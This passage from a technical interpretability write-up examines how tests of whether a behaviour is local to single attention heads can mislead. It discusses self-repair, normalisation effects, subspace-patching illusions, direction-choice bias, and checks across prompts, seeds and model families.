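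The test that keeps only one head's write has a looser precedent in *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al., 2025). Nam et al. trained an adjustable gate for each head in several Llama 3 models and classified heads as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant according to their effect on the task. They found multiple small sets of heads that were each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Finding that two different sets are each sufficient does not show which one the intact model relies on. Similarly, a head that can preserve a behaviour alone in a free run may normally supply only part of the write.

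None of the studies cited here tests the other parts of the procedure, which are to remove a single output direction from each member of a family in turn, keep only one member's write along that direction, exchange the OV matrices of two heads while holding attention fixed, and use one head's weights to predict the total write of all heads on new prompts. The name movers of GPT-2 small would be a convenient first case, because their weights are public and the unembedding matrix supplies u. L9H6 and L9H9 usually attend to the same name, so simply exchanging their OV matrices would reveal little, but the rescaled one-way copy would show whether they read that name in the same way.

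## How an intervention test can mislead

A researcher could run the locality test correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Later parts of the model may compensate for a head's removal, which hides the head's contribution. The write direction u may be a poor choice, or the result may hold only for the prompts and model tested.

### Self-repair

Removing GPT-2 small's three name movers together reduced its logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. On each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output at the last position with that layer's output on other prompts. They compared the direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer.

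For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removal also takes information away from later layers. In the examples shown, one later attention layer began to write more strongly towards the answer, and late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most predictable after removing layer 23 of 32, which explained 92% of the variance in the later changes. Almost all of the response to that removal came from MLPs, so self-repair doesn't always mean that another head takes over.

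Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 learned to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it could still contribute in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text. They defined the quantity as

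```
self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect
```

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In experiments on several model families, self-repair was partial for many late heads, but it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and its prediction improved. For one head in Pythia-410M with substantial direct effects, the size of the direct effect had no clear relation to how much the logit dropped when the head was removed, so ranking heads by that drop could easily miss it.

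Some self-repair involves no response from any head or MLP. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. With all other components fixed,

```
change in logit = (ρ − 1) × logit + ρ × change in direct effect,   ρ = S / S′
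```

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and ρ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. The change in scale has a much smaller effect if the score is a difference between two logits. With a difference of 3.56, as in GPT-2 small's indirect object task, the same removal lowers the difference by 0.44.

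Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100% and advise treating the average only as a rough guide. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored half of the direct effect, 30% of the direct effect would be 60% of the self-repair.

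The type of ablation also affects the result. Rushing and Nanda tested one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had the most effect. S was larger than S′ on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation factor fixed, or using path patching.

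Self-repair can also make a family look larger than it is, because a head that starts writing along u after a removal may have written almost nothing along u beforehand. In the example below, heads 2 and 3 are in later layers than head 1, and the numbers are contributions along u.

| Head | Intact model | After removing head 1's write | Role in the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Main writer |
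| 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Almost none |
| 3 | −0.60 | −0.25 | Opposes head 1 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.20 | |

Removing head 1 lowers the total by only 0.25, although head 1 contributed 1.00. Heads 2 and 3 both respond to the removal, but only head 3 contributed substantially before it. With the 90% threshold, the family consists of heads 1 and 3. A researcher who looked for heads that respond to the removal would wrongly include head 2.

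Head 2 may belong to the family on other text. Rushing and Nanda found that GPT-2's backup name movers sometimes copy names on general text with no head removed. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first one to receive the signal does it and perhaps marks it as done. This can't explain every head, because other heads don't seem to compensate when induction heads or previous-token heads are removed, though that observation is informal.

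More recent work shows that later layers also cancel earlier ones without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not, and the pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Phi.

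Researchers tested whether the second layer was responding to the first by scaling the first layer's output up and down before the second layer read it. The second layer's opposition to the first grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the first layer's output, the second layer often wrote in the direction of what was missing, which resembles self-repair. They caution that such an extreme change puts the model in an unnatural state, and that a separate mechanism could be responsible.

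The cancellation depends on direction. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how strongly the second layer responds to a small change along each direction in the stream. Among the main directions of the first layer's output, some had a response near −1 (complete cancellation) and others had a response near 0.5 (reinforcement). If a head writes along a cancelled direction, direct logit attribution counts the write in full even though the next layer erases it. Removing the head in a free run would then have no effect, even without a backup. These measurements concern whole layers, and MLPs seem to do most of the cancelling, so they don't show how often this happens to an individual head's write along u.

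Locality is a claim about what heads write in the intact model. A head can supply nearly all of the write along u and still be dispensable if other components compensate for its removal, so a small effect when later components can respond doesn't disprove locality. Comparing every component's contribution along u before and after the removal exposes this self-repair, but the family should be chosen only from the contributions measured beforehand. Repeating the removal with the other components held at their intact values then measures its direct effect.

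### Patches that activate a dormant route

Patching along a direction can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It needs only two dimensions. Suppose the first number in an activation differs between two prompts, but nothing later reads it. The second number is zero on both prompts, but later components would respond if it changed. Now patch from prompt A into prompt B along the diagonal v:

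```
A = (1, 0)      B = (−1, 0)      v = (1, 1) / √2

patched B = B + (v · A − v · B) v
          = (−1, 0) + √2 v
          = (0, 1)
```

The patch turns a difference in the unread number into a change in the number that later components read, so the answer may change as if the model stored the relevant information along v. Copying the whole activation from A instead gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the output.

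Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small's indirect object task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name mover heads use it to attend to the other name. Makelov and colleagues looked for this signal with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the answer. They applied it to the hidden layer of the layer-8 MLP, which appears to play little part in the task, and to the residual stream after layer 8. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. A value above 100% means the patch reversed the model's preference between the names on average.

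| Patch | MLP hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Along only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, "later weights" means its own output matrix, and for the residual stream it means the name movers' query matrices. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that the output matrix maps to zero. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect without the part that the query matrices map to zero. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones. This is strong evidence that a successful patch doesn't show that a component has learned anything relevant.

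Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can have an unread part too. Their main example is Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which copies a number x through three hidden units:

```
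hidden units: (x, 0, x)      output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3
```

Makelov and colleagues call the third unit's direction faithful and the diagonal of the first two units illusory. Patching along either direction from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues split the third unit's direction into the part that the output weights read, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the rest. Patching along the first part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction called faithful fails their check.

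But this result depends on leaving that part at its reduced length. Patching along a one-dimensional subspace normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling the part to that length makes the output 5 again. The illusory direction also gives 5, because this network has only one output and the part of any direction that affects it must point along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6 and does better than the faithful one. The check can't separate the two directions with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden units can exchange the two roles. Their case depends more on the evidence from GPT-2.

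Wu and colleagues also object to that evidence because patching along the MLP direction switched the model's answer to the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a 50% reduction in a logit difference may mean only that a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true when the original difference is tiny, but here it averaged about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction is roughly 1.6 logits. As Makelov and colleagues argue, three components with effects of this size could together reverse the answer.

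The choice of measure matters just as much for heads. Wu and colleagues trained a direction for the name-order signal in each layer-8 head separately, and no head alone changed any answers as predicted. Intervening on the two most important heads together changed less than 20% of answers as predicted, while intervening on the output of the whole attention layer changed about 48%. They conclude that the signal is spread over several heads. But suppose three identical heads could each shift a difference of 3.5 by 1.5. Only all three together would change the answer. The 0% result is evidence that no single head is sufficient, but it doesn't show that the separate heads write nothing useful or that only their sum is meaningful.

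Makelov and colleagues' argument is a reason to choose u from directions in the residual stream that a known later component reads. Wu and colleagues give a reason not to reject a direction merely because no later component reads part of it. They also emphasise training on many examples and testing on others, since a direction trained on one pair of facts may only insert the second answer.

Removing a write can cause the same problem as patching. Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length one in the stream. Nothing reads a, a later component reads b, and u = (a + b)/√2. If a head writes only a, removing its write along u gives

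```
a − (u · a) u = a − (a + b)/2 = a/2 − b/2
```

The removal has added −b/2 to the stream, so the head appears to matter even though it wrote nothing along b. This can happen when u comes from a sparse autoencoder or from a search for effective patches. The direct effect on a logit difference is not distorted this way when u points along the difference between the two unembedding vectors, because the logit difference depends only on the stream's component in that direction.

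An experimenter can check for a dormant route by finding which part of u the intended reader uses, repeating the intervention along that part at length one, and measuring whether the heads' contributions along it differ between prompts in the intact model. If a large effect disappears in the repeated test, or the contributions stay constant until the intervention, this suggests that the experiment created the route.

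### Directions that come from the heads themselves

A real, readable direction can still bias the test. Suppose a researcher compares two kinds of prompt, and the outputs of three heads change by (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The table shows the results for three sources of u.

| Source of u | u | Contributions | Effective number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1's own output | (1, 0, 0) | 2; 0; 0 | 1 |
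| Sum of the three outputs | (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 1.15; 1.15; 1.15 | 3 |
| A later component's read direction | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.6; 1.2; 0 | 2.0 |

The heads do the same thing in all three rows. Taking u from head 1 makes the behaviour look local, and taking it from the sum makes it look shared. In this example, the component that uses the information responds to two of the heads, and neither choice reveals that.

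The bias is larger in a realistic number of dimensions. For twelve unrelated heads whose outputs have equal length and random directions in a 768-dimensional stream, the effective number of heads is about 1.7 if u is one head's output and nearly 12 if u is the sum of all twelve. A result near 12 from the sum is therefore expected by chance when the heads have equal strength. The sum doesn't always suggest sharing, though, because one head with a much larger output than the others would still dominate.

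Testing on new prompts won't remove this bias. If head 1 consistently writes along its own direction, it will do so on the new prompts too.

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* where the direction comes from the head under study. They asked models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and found two heads in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B that strongly affected the answer. For each head, they found the direction along which its output varied most. Adding more of this direction to the head's output shifted the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" almost linearly, and often changed the answer.

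This is good evidence that later layers respond to the direction. It doesn't show how much of the signal the head normally supplies, because adding a vector to one head's output has the same effect on the residual stream as adding it to the output of any other head in the layer. Patching the heads' actual outputs is better evidence of their role. The difference between the unembedding vectors of "Yes" and "No" would be a more neutral u for testing locality. Bhardia and colleagues already use this difference to score individual neurons.

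Two comparisons expose the bias. The researcher can recompute the contributions three times, deriving u from the head, then from the layer's sum, then from an independent later reader. If the classification changes, only the result from the later reader is evidence of what that reader receives. The researcher can also shuffle the labels of the two kinds of prompt, derive u again the same way, and repeat the calculation. If the shuffled labels give the same degree of locality or sharing, the procedure produced that result.

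### One template, one seed, one model family

Even an unbiased result may apply only to a particular experiment. Bhardia and colleagues' comparison of six models shows how much the choice of model can matter. All six answered at least 98% of the number questions correctly. In the Qwen models, patching pointed to one or two heads in a middle or late layer:

- Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B each had two leading heads.
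- Qwen3-4B had one.
- In Qwen2.5-7B, one head had the largest effect.

In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the information reportedly appeared earlier and was spread over more components. Equal accuracy on a task is therefore poor evidence that two models distribute the computation across their components in the same way.

Comparing the Llama and Gemma models with the Qwen models doesn't isolate the cause of the difference, because the Llama and Gemma models are larger than any of the Qwen models and are the only two that Bhardia and colleagues label as instruction-tuned. Venkatesh's comparison of Pythia and Qwen2.5 has a similar weakness. Finding one or two leading heads by patching also doesn't show that the circuit is local to a head, because it doesn't measure how much the other heads write along a fixed direction u.

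The prompts also limit the result. Bhardia and colleagues found the same general pattern for two-, four- and eight-digit numbers in Qwen2.5-3B, so the result doesn't depend on one length. But in each pair of prompts, the first number was larger when the answer was "Yes" and smaller when it was "No", so the test can't distinguish a head that encodes that the first number is larger from one that simply promotes "Yes". Adding questions of the form "Is 1923 < 1987?" would separate the two.

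Makelov and colleagues found that a learned direction could overfit when the training prompts contained only a few names, so they tested their directions with different names, objects, places and sentence templates. A test of locality needs the same variety, as the country-matching head in *HeadVis* showed.

Retraining the same architecture from a different random seed is a separate check. Heads with matching attention patterns can exchange OV weights, so one run could end with a single head that writes strongly and another with several that write more weakly, while both models give the same answers. Studying one trained model can't show whether training usually produces one arrangement over the other.

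When two models are trained from different seeds, head 5 in one has no special relation to head 5 in the other. Their residual streams needn't share coordinates either, so cosines between the two models' read vectors mean little. Researchers can instead compare quantities that don't depend on head numbering or residual-stream coordinates, such as the leading head's share of the total write and how each head's contribution varies across the same prompts.

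The effects that can mislead an intervention test may also vary between models. Self-repair has appeared in several model families, but the cancellation between neighbouring layers is absent from GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence about individual heads. The cancellation can also change during training. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent cancellation after 5% of training, but it had begun to appear in the middle layers by 21%.

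Repeating the whole procedure on another template, another seed and another model family can show whether a result depends on scope, provided the thresholds stay the same and the heads are selected afresh each time. If one head supplies 90% of the write in one model and 40% in the next, the behaviour is head-local only in the first, and any claim about it should name that model and the prompts.
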